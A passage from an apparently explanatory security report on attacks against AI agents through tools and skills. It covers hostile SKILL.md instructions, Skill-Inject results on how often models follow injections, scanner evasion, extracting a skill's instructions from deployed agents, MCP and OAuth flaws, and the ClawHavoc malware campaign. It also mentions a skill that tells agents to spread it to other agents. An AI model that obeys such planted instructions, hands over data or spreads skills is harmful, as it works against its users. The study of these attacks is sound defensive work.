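A more basic cause of the false alarms is that honest and hostile developers can write tool descriptions in the same way. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 real tool descriptions and found risky phrasing, such as offers to include relevant context or to proceed automatically, in about a quarter of them. A stricter filter will therefore block more honest tools as well as more hostile ones. A client could reduce the false alarms by applying the strictest checks only to tools from unfamiliar servers,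 or to calls that send data out or delete it.

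## How can a skill be used to attack an agent?

A malicious instruction is easier to disguise in a skill than in a tool definition, because a skill consists of instructions, and many legitimate skills include instructions to send, save or delete things. An instruction to upload a file, which looks out of place in the definition of a tool that adds numbers, can look normal in a skill. The table shows the main kinds of attack, with the weekly sales report as an example.

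| Attack | Where the harm is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | SKILL.md | A step that copies each report to an outside "archive" |
| Harmful code | A bundled script | `totals.py` adds up the sales and also copies saved passwords |
| Instructions and code that are harmful only together | Split between SKILL.md and a script | `totals.py` keeps a log with customers' names, and SKILL.md says to attach the log to the email |
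| Late instructions | A file or web page that the agent opens during the task | An extra recipient in a guide that the agent opens only for the year-end report |
| No payload in the package | The commands that the agent writes, or the software that it fetches | SKILL.md describes a "clean-up", and the agent writes the commands that delete the sales records |

### Harmful instructions in SKILL.md

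*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making presentations. Most of its SKILL.md is legitimate design advice, but one instruction is to back up every document to a central server, which belongs to the attacker. The same instruction would be harmless in a company that had its own central backup server, so a reviewer cannot judge it from the wording alone.

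Hostile text in the header of SKILL.md can do more harm than the same text further down, because the header's description is in the system prompt even if the skill never runs. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer who studies the instructions but skims the header gives less attention to the more consequential part of the file.

Harmful instructions can also need only the agent's normal ability to read files. In February 2026, the security vendor Mitiga published a skill that looked like a testing utility. According to Li and colleagues, it sent out a developer's entire project within four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

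### Harmful code in a bundled script

Since the model usually sees only a script's output, a script can do its advertised job and something harmful as well without arousing suspicion.

Reading the script first doesn't always help, because the script may install other software. In January 2026, the security vendor SafeDep demonstrated an attack with a script that named a software library without specifying a version. During review, the library was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version after the review, and the script would download it the next time it ran.

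Li and colleagues note that fixing the version in advance would prevent this attack with almost no effort from the skill's author. But a hostile author has no reason to do this, so the client or the marketplace would have to require it.

### Instructions and code that are harmful only together

*SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) describes an altered version of a skill for building MCP servers. The new text in SKILL.md recommends keeping a record of each test so that developers can compare failures. A new helper function adds the connection settings to the messages sent to the model. Both changes resemble good engineering practice, but together they copy access tokens into the conversation.

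A scanner that looks for suspicious network requests would find none here. To complete the theft, the attacker still needs a way to read the conversation, such as through stored logs.

In another of their examples, the attacker alters a spreadsheet skill whose scripts already handle macros and temporary files for the office program LibreOffice. The altered scripts keep some of these files in a hidden folder and reuse them, which SKILL.md describes as a way to start faster, so code that the attacker controls remains on the computer after the task ends.

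### Instructions that arrive late

Because of progressive disclosure, someone who tests a skill on a few typical tasks may never trigger a hostile reference file.

External web pages are harder to check because their owners can change them after the review. Li and colleagues describe how researchers at the security vendor Air Security exploited this in June 2026. Their skill contained no malicious content, but it included an instruction to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review and gained users, they added the attack to that page and took control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the security scanners they used flagged the skill. Pinning would not have helped, since the skill's own files never changed.

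Air Security also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12%) referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. This figure measures exposure, and most of those sources may well be ordinary documentation.

### Packages with no payload of their own

SKILL-INJECT includes a ransomware attack written as a "data security" guideline in a skill for Python programming. The guideline tells the agent to lock the user's documents in password-protected archives, send the password to a server and delete the originals. The skill contains no malicious program, because the agent carries out the steps itself with the user's permissions. Antivirus software that searches for known malicious files would therefore find nothing to match.

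An agent can also fetch harmful software because of an honest author's mistake. Language models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages, and authors who write skills with a model's help may leave these names in. The security vendor Aikido found skills with commands that called for non-existent packages. Attackers later registered the names, so an unchanged skill could then install an attacker's code.

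### The consent gap

Li and colleagues use "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they are approving and what a skill can then do. The user agrees to the actions that the skill declares, but installation grants every action available to the agent. The gap consists of the available actions that the skill did not declare. The grant carries over to later sessions.

In December 2025, researchers at the security vendor Cato Networks demonstrated an attack using a skill presented as a tool for converting images to GIFs. Once a user approved and ran it, a bundled script downloaded the MedusaLocker ransomware and encrypted the user's files. The agent received normal output and reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues call this the first public demonstration of ransomware running through a skill.

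The skill's harmless description helped the attackers only by making people more likely to install it. A skill that sounded more dangerous would not have given them more permissions.

Asking the user to approve each command would offer only limited protection. The user would see a request to run the converter's helper script, which is what they had asked for, and approving it would allow everything inside the script. A sandbox that blocked downloads or limited which files the script could change would be more useful.

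### Testing agents with Skill-Inject

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often agents follow hostile instructions in otherwise legitimate skills. They wrote 71 injections for 23 skills, which covered tasks such as editing documents, taking payments and training models. Thirty were "obvious" injections that an agent should never follow, such as instructions to delete all the user's files or send phishing links to every contact. The other 41, like the backup instruction in the presentation skill, were "contextual", meaning they would be acceptable in some organisations but harmful in others.

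They paired the injections with ordinary user tasks that called for the affected skill, which gave 76 obvious and 126 contextual pairs. For each run, they put the agent in an isolated container with the task's files. A separate model then used the agent's answer, the files and the command history to judge whether the user's task had succeeded and whether the attack had.

In the main test, the attacker could add text only to the body of SKILL.md. For the contextual injections, the researchers also varied the security policy in the agent's context. One version authorised the action, for example by stating that backups to this server were approved, and another prohibited it. Following the injection is correct under the first policy and a clear failure under the second, but more ambiguous when there is no policy.

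The table gives the share of injections that each model followed in its developer's own client (Codex CLI, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, prohibited | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
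| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% |

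These results come from 139 contextual and 82 obvious cases, slightly more than the benchmark's stated totals. Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest injections without a policy, but it completed the fewest user tasks, at 64.8%. GPT-5.2 completed 96.1% and was still more resistant than most models, so a model can resist these attacks and still complete most user tasks.

Prohibiting the action gave some protection, lowering the average across the 11 models from 42.5% to 30.3%. But a model that understood the policies would follow nearly all authorised instructions and almost no prohibited ones. The largest difference between authorised and prohibited runs was 29.5 percentage points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

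Opus 4.5 even followed authorised instructions less often than prohibited ones. In one run, it did what the user had asked but refused to run the approved backup script because it mistook the policy for part of an attack. The mistake was understandable, because the researchers had wrapped each policy in a notice in capital letters that ordered the model to comply, and real injections often look like that. They tried other wordings for Opus, but none reliably improved the results.

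The attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could do more than add text to the body of SKILL.md. Putting the harmful part in a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the model ran the script without reading it.

Adding one hostile sentence to the skill's description also helped the attacker. For three models under a prohibiting policy, it raised the average rate from 26.1% to 43.7%, nearly cancelling out the policy's benefit. The average was 46.8% in runs with neither the policy nor the sentence.

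Attackers can also try more than once. The researchers tested each obvious injection in several versions, varying the skill, the task and the injection's position in the file. At least one version worked for 83.3% of the injections against Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% against Opus 4.5. The position of the hostile line affected success much more than the user's task did.

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "an explicit, grounded notion of context and authorization". They recommend treating skills as untrusted by default and giving each one only the permissions it needs. Actions with outside effects, such as uploading a file, should require authorisation that takes into account the current task and the skill's source.

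The policy results support this conclusion well, but the success rates are probably out of date for some newer models. The test used 2025 models, and the newest Claude models did much better than older ones in the July 2026 tests of tool poisoning. On the other hand, the injections were simple, and nobody tailored them to a particular model.

### SkillMutator and its scanner

SKILL-INJECT tests what happens after an agent loads a hostile skill, while Kim and colleagues study whether a scanner could detect one before installation. They started with 17 of Anthropic's official skills and used language models to add attacks from 13 categories, including data theft, hidden advertising and weakened security settings.

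The attacking model first studied what the skill normally did and chose attacks that would fit in with that behavior. It then edited the skill's instructions and scripts, and revised its edits if a scanner detected them. Of the 187 final skills, GPT-4o-mini produced 48, GPT-5.4-mini 63 and GPT-5.4 76.

The table gives detection rates for the 76 skills that GPT-5.4 altered.

| Scanner | Type | Attacks detected |
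|---|---|---|
| SkillScan | Commercial skill scanner | 1.3% |
| LLM-Guard | Prompt injection detector | 4.0% |
| skill-security-scan | Open-source skill scanner | 7.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Commercial skill scanner | 9.2% |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection detector | 10.5% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection detector | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Small open model, before training | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General model | 23.7% |
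| GPT-5.4-mini | General model | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The same small model, after training | 88.2% |

The skill-security-scan and Snyk scanners scored low partly because the attacking model had revised its skills in response to them. Their results show what a determined attacker could achieve, and less careful attacks would be easier to catch. SkillScan did even worse, though it was not used in that process.

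For their own defence, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, so the company need not send its skills to an outside provider. The training data consisted of 1,219 altered community skills and GPT-5.4's analyses of them. Each analysis had four steps:

1. Work out the skill's declared purpose and what it needs to do to achieve it.
2. List everything in the files that goes beyond that purpose.
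3. Match these findings to security principles, such as telling the user about lasting changes.
4. Assign them to categories of attack.

Training on step 1 alone gave a detection rate of 1.3%. Adding step 2 raised it to 25.0%, step 3 to 57.9% and step 4 to 67.1%. The rate reached 79.0% when the researchers corrected training examples in which GPT-5.4 had missed the planted attack, and 88.2% when they made the trained model begin its answer at step 4.

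The trained model caught 67 attacks and GPT-5.4 caught 66, effectively a tie. GPT-5.4 had also written the attacks, supplied the training analyses and judged the results, which could have biased the comparison. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, the trained model still scored slightly higher, 85.5% to 81.6%.

The researchers then tried it on 200 real skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. It flagged 73 of the 100 that the marketplace had labelled suspicious and 8 of the 100 labelled clean. An 8% false alarm rate would be a burden at scale, because 800 of every 10,000 clean skills would be flagged.

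The benchmark also doesn't show that all 187 altered skills would do harm, because it tested only whether scanners detected the changes, not whether an agent would carry them out.

### Are the weaknesses structural?

Li and colleagues organise the threats to skills into three layers, seven categories and 19 scenarios. For each scenario, they judge whether anyone could mitigate it without changing the skill specification.

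| Layer | Category | Scenarios | Possible without changing the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and trust | Supply chain compromise | Lookalike names; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; invented package names that attackers register; copies that survive a takedown | Yes, except for surviving copies |
| Delivery and trust | Consent abuse | The consent gap; changes after installation; declared limits that some clients ignore | No |
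| Attacks at runtime | Prompt injection | Hostile text in SKILL.md; hostile text that the skill retrieves | Only for retrieved text |
| Attacks at runtime | Code execution | Malicious scripts; software libraries that turn malicious later; code fetched from a web address | Yes, except for fetched code |
| Attacks at runtime | Data theft | Stolen credentials; stolen environment variables, which often hold keys; stolen project code | No |
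| Lasting and spreading effects | Persistence | Poisoned instruction files; altered configuration | Yes |
| Lasting and spreading effects | Spread between agents | Hostile instructions that one agent passes to another | No |

Seven documented incidents, including the ClawHavoc campaign against ClawHub, cover 11 of the 19 scenarios. Li and colleagues found no documented case of a skill attack spreading from one agent to another.

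They argue that the most severe threats are structural, meaning they come from the design of skills and would remain even if every client worked correctly. They identify three causes: nothing separates instructions from data, one approval lasts indefinitely, and the specification doesn't require clients to enforce the limits a skill declares. In their view, small fixes alone cannot solve any of these.

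The paper rates 9 of its 19 attack scenarios as possible to mitigate under the current specification, 8 as requiring changes to it, and 2 as having no known solution. The risk also depends heavily on the client. The same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can have the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation features.

One objection is that ordinary package managers have most of the same weaknesses. Developers use npm and PyPI to install JavaScript and Python code from strangers. They approve a package once, its code can then do whatever their permissions allow, and a later version may be malicious. Attackers also use lookalike package names, and removing a package from the registry does not delete installed copies. If companies can accept these risks for packages, they could arguably manage skills in the same way.

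Li and colleagues accept much of the comparison between skills and software packages. They liken today's skill marketplaces to the early years of npm and PyPI, and advise companies to treat skills like any other software dependency. Some protections from package managers could also be used for skills, such as lockfiles, which record the exact version and hash of each package.

They see one difference in where the harm occurs, since a compromised skill acts in the user's own environment and not just inside one application. This distinction is not very convincing, because a malicious package can also run on a developer's computer, as `function-color` would have done in the Forever case.

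An attacker can subvert a skill with a single sentence and no code. A signature or lockfile can prove that the sentence has not changed, but it can't show what an agent will do with it, because that depends on the model and the user's request.

The argument that the weakness is structural is therefore strong for hostile instructions but weaker for consent and supply chains, where much of the problem is familiar and a better specification could help.

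### Extracting a skill from a deployed agent

Skills can also be the target of an attack. Some companies build agents around private skills that contain expert knowledge, and marketplaces such as Claw Mart sell skills. If a customer can get the agent to reveal a skill's instructions, they can copy or resell them.

In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested skill stealing with 120 requests for the contents of SKILL.md. They started with 10 basic requests and phrased each in 12 ways. Some versions gave a supposed reason, such as education, and others included examples or asked the model to work step by step. They sent each request up to three times to OpenCode, a coding agent, and scored the best answer.

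Plain requests recovered the complete text in 48% of cases on average across five models, ranging from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 90% for GPT-5. Asking for step-by-step work raised the average to 72%, the highest of the 12 versions. Counting only exact copies understates the leak, since a separate model estimated that DeepSeek's answers to the plain requests revealed 69% of the content.

The attack worked on other agents too. Claude Code, running the MiniMax-M2.7 model, gave exact copies of the skill in 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the wording. Codex gave no exact copies because it made errors when encoding the text, but its answers still contained most of the skill. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers extracted the skill from the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

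The main target was `find-skills`, a popular public skill that stood in for a private one. In the basic test, nobody had told the agent to keep the skill secret, so it had little reason to refuse. A simple instruction not to reveal the skill reduced exact recovery from 48% to 18% for plain requests. A longer instruction reduced exact recovery to 0% for all 12 versions, although the agents still paraphrased some of the content.

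Wang and colleagues also tested a filter on incoming requests. It blocked all 120 attacks and none of 120 harmless questions, but these were the benchmark's own requests, and a real attacker would try others. An attacker may evade a filter on the agent's answers by asking for a translation or paraphrase of the skill. When the researchers did this, exact copies almost disappeared, but the answers still contained an estimated 85% to 96% of the skill.

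The paper reports that its own output filter let nearly all of these answers through. The filter should block any answer that reveals more than 60% of the content, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

This attack matters most for agents that a company hosts and offers to the public. On a user's own computer it is usually unnecessary, because the user can open SKILL.md. A company hosting an agent has to leave the instructions in the context window, because the model needs them to do the task, but it can keep passwords and confidential data out of the skill and move valuable calculations to a separate server that returns only the result.

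## What flaws in servers, clients and credentials can be exploited?

A company that moves part of a skill to its own server also has to secure that server. The programs around a model can contain ordinary software flaws. Attackers can often exploit these without deceiving the model, or by using it only to pass a harmful value from one program to another. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, lists 34 threats to MCP deployments and classes 19 of them as conventional.

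### Flaws in tool servers

Command injection can occur when a server builds an operating system command by pasting an argument into a line of text. Suppose a tool called `export_report` passes a file name to a conversion program this way. The shell that interprets the line treats some characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a file name containing them can run a second command with the server's permissions. The developer can prevent this by starting the conversion program directly and passing the file name as a separate value, much as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

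Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a tool is supposed to use. A file path can include steps up to the parent folder, so a tool that should read only sales reports might return a password file. The server should work out the file's final location, then check that it is inside the permitted folder. Searching the path for suspicious text is less reliable, because the same location can be written in several ways.

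In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a program to send a web request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, a tool that fetches any web page could open an administration page on a company's internal network. If the tool runs on a rented cloud machine, it could also reach an internal service that provides the machine's credentials.

Model Context Protocol explains that a hostile server can also get a client to request internal addresses by supplying them when the client looks up how to log in. Checking each address once is not enough, because a harmless-looking site can redirect the request to an internal machine or point its name at one after the check. For clients that run on a server, Model Context Protocol recommends sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

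A tool can receive harmful arguments even if only the model is supposed to call it, because the model writes arguments using everything in its context window, including text from strangers. If a customer's order note contains a harmful file name, the model may copy it into a call while doing what the user asked. Training the model to ignore hostile instructions may not help, because the model has not followed one. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that an operator may later switch to a weaker model. Anyone who can reach an unprotected server can also call the tool directly, without going through the model.

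Servers therefore have to treat every argument as untrusted, including those that look incidental. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics tool. An attacker changes a parameter called `context` to make the tool read or write files, although the mathematical input and output both look valid. The guidance also cites CVE-2025-49596, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. It describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test servers. Before version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, crafted messages could make the program run an attacker's code.

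Some server flaws have affected many organisations at once. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025 exposed data across customer accounts and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Another flaw, in the MCP component of a WordPress plugin, let attackers gain higher privileges and affected more than 100,000 sites.

These figures describe single incidents and do not show what share of public servers are vulnerable. Noma's finding that one in four popular servers allowed arbitrary code execution doesn't show this either, since some servers are designed to run code. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication, but gives no rate.

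### The confused deputy

Many remote tool servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user approves the request on a web page, and an authorization server sends the program a code. The program exchanges the code for an access token, which generally works for anyone who holds it.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into using that access for them. Suppose Maria, a sales manager, keeps her files in an online service called FileBox. Her agent reaches them through DocsBridge, an MCP server that acts as a proxy, passing requests on to FileBox. DocsBridge identifies itself to FileBox with one fixed ID, whichever client it is working for. It also lets new clients register automatically. Model Context Protocol describes how an attack on such a proxy could work:

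1. Maria connects her agent to DocsBridge. FileBox asks whether DocsBridge may use her files, and she agrees. FileBox stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent.
2. The attacker registers a new client with DocsBridge and gives their own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. Maria clicks the link, and DocsBridge passes her browser to FileBox under its usual ID. FileBox finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
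5. DocsBridge issues a code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a DocsBridge token and uses it to access FileBox as Maria.

The attack does not involve a model. FileBox has a valid record of Maria's consent, but she agreed only to let DocsBridge use her files for her own agent. FileBox cannot tell the two clients apart because requests from both arrive under DocsBridge's ID.

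DocsBridge can fix this by asking Maria to approve each new client before sending her to FileBox. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the code. DocsBridge must also wait for her to agree before storing the value that links her browser to this login. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a link that skips the consent page.

Two other OAuth protections would not stop this attack. PKCE ties a login code to a secret held by whoever started the login, but here the attacker started it. Checking that the token is meant for DocsBridge does not help either, because DocsBridge issued it.

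### Tokens that work in too many places

A token's audience is the service that is supposed to accept it. Suppose Maria also uses a travel-booking server that relies on the same login system as DocsBridge. If DocsBridge does not check the audience, a dishonest operator of the travel server could use the token received from Maria's client to access DocsBridge.

DocsBridge would have a further flaw, called token passthrough, if it passed the token it received on to FileBox. FileBox might treat the token as already checked by DocsBridge. FileBox's logs could also list the wrong program as the source of the request, which would make a theft harder to investigate.

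Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits both mistakes. A server must reject tokens not intended for it and use a separate token for any service behind it. Clients must also name the intended server when they request a token. The login vendor WorkOS (2026) says that this requirement for clients dates from June 2025, and that developers still widely omit both it and the server's check that a token is intended for it.

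A token with the right audience can still grant too much access. OAuth calls its permissions scopes, and a thief can do far more with a token whose scopes cover every file, database and administrative function than with one that can only read a sales folder. The NSA criticises GitHub's MCP server because the user gave its tools broad access to private and public projects instead of selecting specific ones.

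The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. But if the server does not name the scopes it needs at the start, the client requests every scope the server lists. The user can refuse, but an ordinary user may not know which scopes are necessary. Server developers can avoid such broad requests by naming specific scopes and publishing a short list.

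### Clients that act before asking

A client's trust prompt protects the user only if the client waits for the answer. Three flaws in Claude Code let it proceed before the user answered, and a flaw in Cursor let an old approval cover a new command.

| Flaw | Client | What could happen without the user's consent | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | A changed server entry ran a new command | 1.3 |
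| CVE-2025-65099 | Claude Code | Plugins for Yarn, a package manager, ran code from the project | 1.0.39 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | Code in the project ran before the user accepted the trust prompt | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | The client sent requests, possibly with the user's API key, to an address set by the project | 2.0.65 |

The Cursor attack begins with a harmless MCP server entry in a shared project. After a developer approves the entry, the attacker replaces its command with a malicious one. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) confirms that Cursor versions 1.2.4 and below gave no warning and did not require approval again. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or the files on the developer's computer. The record rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency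 CISA noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in August 2025.

This resembles changing a tool definition after approval, except that the client runs the new command directly, without a model having to read anything. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) described the flaw for the security vendor Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136* and named it MCPoison. According to The Hacker News (2025), Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it later that month by asking for approval whenever an entry changes. The fix blocks this attack, but an unchanged entry can still run different code later if its command always downloads the latest version of a program.

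CVE-2025-59536 has the highest published severity score of the Claude Code flaws, at 8.7. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) attributes it to a bug in the trust prompt. An attacker could exploit it only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, as a developer might after downloading a project to look at it. MITRE (2025) describes the same condition for the Yarn flaw, which affected only users of Yarn 3.0 or later.

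According to the official record of CVE-2026-21852, the request-address flaw described earlier, Claude Code read the setting and began sending requests before it showed the trust prompt. A user who refused the prompt could already have lost their API key. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.3.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), another Check Point report, traced such attacks to three kinds of project configuration: MCP servers, environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) and hooks (commands that the client runs automatically at set points). SecurityWeek reports that Claude Code needed the user's permission to run other files in a project but ran hook commands without it, and that project settings could also override the user's approval of MCP servers.

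Anthropic has patched all three flaws in the table, and users with automatic updates should already have the fixes. The patches make the trust prompt work as intended, but a developer who trusts a hostile project may still allow its settings to take effect.

Clients can also run code when a user adds or logs in to a server. The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. During login, a hostile server can supply a web address that contains a command, which may run if the client opens the address through a shell. Clients must therefore accept only web addresses and open them without a shell.

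### The NSA's recommendations

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA advises organisations to choose maintained MCP projects, keep an inventory of what they have installed and apply security updates. It also recommends scanning the network for servers that employees have set up without approval or left open without a login.

For servers in use, the guidance recommends checking every parameter against its expected range and context, running tools in a sandbox, and using a proxy to restrict outgoing connections to approved destinations. Logs should record the exact parameters and identities involved in each call, which would help an investigator find a harmful argument that a model copied from an email.

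The NSA also prefers a local MCP server for private data. A local server keeps the data away from an outside operator, but it may have direct access to the user's files, so a malicious one could do more damage than a remote one. An organisation that follows this advice should check the server's code before installing it.

The NSA recommends adding signatures and expiry times to individual messages so that recipients can detect altered or repeated ones. This is harder to adopt because MCP does not provide it, so the developers of the client and the server would have to agree on a method. Signatures also would not stop harmful arguments, since a legitimate client could sign a call that contains them.

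### What changed in July 2026

The guidance refers to the November 2025 version of MCP, in which a server could give a client a session ID, and an attacker who stole the ID could sometimes impersonate the user. The July 2026 revision addresses some of the guidance's concerns about sessions by removing them, so there is no longer a session ID to steal.

Servers that need to remember something between calls now give the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. If the server accepts any valid number, an attacker who guesses another user's number can see or change that user's cart. Model Context Protocol therefore prohibits servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It recommends random handles that work only for the user who received them.

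The new design also makes handles visible to the model. Model Context Protocol presents this as an advantage, because the model can pass a handle from one tool to another. But a prompt injection could make the model reveal a handle or replace it with a different one. Tying each handle to its user would make a leaked handle useless to anyone else, though the model could still use the wrong cart if the user has several.

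Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also lists several changes to authorization.

| Change | What it helps prevent | What remains for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients check which authorization server issued a login response, if the response includes this | An attacker's server receiving a code issued by an honest one | Authorization servers have to include the issuer, which the specification only recommends |
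| Clients keep separate credentials for each authorization server | Reuse of credentials with an attacker's server | Clients have to store credentials by issuer and register again if the server changes |
| A metadata document on the web replaces automatic registration as the preferred way to identify a client | A client claiming a web domain that it does not control | Authorization servers still have to warn users about addresses on their own computer |

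The metadata document shows who controls a web domain, but not which program on a user's computer is receiving a login code. A malicious program already running on that computer could present a legitimate client's document and wait for the code at a local address. The approval page would show the user the legitimate client's name.

In *The New MCP Specification*, written for the vendor Akamai before the final release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the revision moves much of the responsibility for security to developers. For example, clients can attach their own metadata to a request, and it is not signed. If a server relies on a metadata field to identify administrators, an attacker could gain administrator powers by setting that field.

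They also warn about requests whose new HTTP headers name one tool while the body names another. A gateway that checks only the header could allow a call it was supposed to block. The revision defines an error for mismatched headers, so a server can reject the request, but such a gateway depends on the server to do so. Attackers can also exploit long background tasks by using little computing power to start many jobs that need a lot of it, then disconnecting. Operators can limit the damage with per-user quotas.

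Zavodchik and colleagues also credit the revision with stricter login rules, including PKCE, but the Model Context Protocol's list of changes does not include PKCE. Authorization remains optional. Automatic client registration still works for compatibility with older systems, so a proxy like DocsBridge must still ask for consent for each client.

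## How do malicious tools and skills reach an agent and get chosen?

Flaws like these expose people who already use a particular client or server. An attacker with a malicious tool or skill must first get it onto other people's computers, often through a registry, a public catalogue from which users and agents install packages. The package has to pass any checks at upload, appear near the top of search results and be chosen by the model over the alternatives. The attacker can also publish a harmless package and change it later. Attackers sometimes bypass registries, as with the instruction file in the Downloads folder. MCP servers have registries too, but the best-documented cases involve skills.

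### Upload: the ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security vendor Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

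The skills offered features that many people want, such as YouTube video summaries or cryptocurrency tracking. Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own. Their documentation looked professional, but the prerequisites section listed another program to install first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Another security vendor, Snyk (2026), describes how a similar attack looks to the user. Someone asks their agent to check their Gmail, the agent offers to install a Google skill from ClawHub, and the user agrees. The agent reads the skill's instructions, tells the user that the skill needs one more program, and gives them a link to it. The program is malware, and the user installs it themselves, following the advice of an agent they trust.

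Published counts of malicious skills in ClawHavoc range from 341 to 1,184, partly because people counted at different times. As Koi kept scanning, its count rose about 2.4 times, from 341 to 824 by 16 February. Over the same period, the ClawHub registry nearly quadrupled to more than 10,700 skills. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) cites a news report whose headline attributes all 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHavoc.

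The totals also depend on which skills each counter attributes to the campaign and whether they include skills no longer in the registry. Even within Koi's first report, the category figures add up to 345, more than the 341 skills Koi found. None of these numbers measures how many people ran the malware.

Multiple sources confirm the campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes malicious skills on ClawHub, with updates on 2 and 3 February as more appeared. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, notes that the security vendor Trend Micro separately confirmed that ClawHub skills were spreading Atomic Stealer.

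According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a fake skill called `clawhub` disappeared from the ClawHub registry on 3 February, but a variant called `clawdhub1` remained available, with nearly 100 installations. ClawHub later added a way for users to report suspicious skills.

A skill's author can also try to get agents to distribute it. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found a skill called `wake-up` that instructed agents to spread it to other agents. The skill counted these "infections" and recorded who had referred whom. An agent that obeyed would pass the skill on without anyone searching a registry.

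### Search ranking

Many registries search by meaning. They turn the query and each skill's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and rank the skills by closeness to the query. A skill's author writes its text, so they can tune it to rank higher.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 100 popular ClawHub skills in five categories, including email, travel and tax. A program searched for additions to each skill's SKILL.md that made the skill match a category more closely. Each addition was 20 tokens long, about 1% of the average file. When the program tuned the additions against one of OpenAI's embedding models, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases.

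When ranked against the top 20 skills in its category, the altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. An average skill in a group of 20 reaches the top ten 50% of the time and the top three 15% of the time, so the top-three result is more impressive. When the additions were tuned on a different embedding model, the skill reached the top three in only 14–24% of cases. An attacker therefore gains a lot from being able to test wording against the model the registry uses.

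ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues modelled its ranking of a skill s for a query q as

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads(s))

where S_lex measures shared words and S_vec measures similar meaning. Because of the logarithm, early downloads count for most. Going from 0 to 9 downloads raises the score as much as going from 9 to 99.

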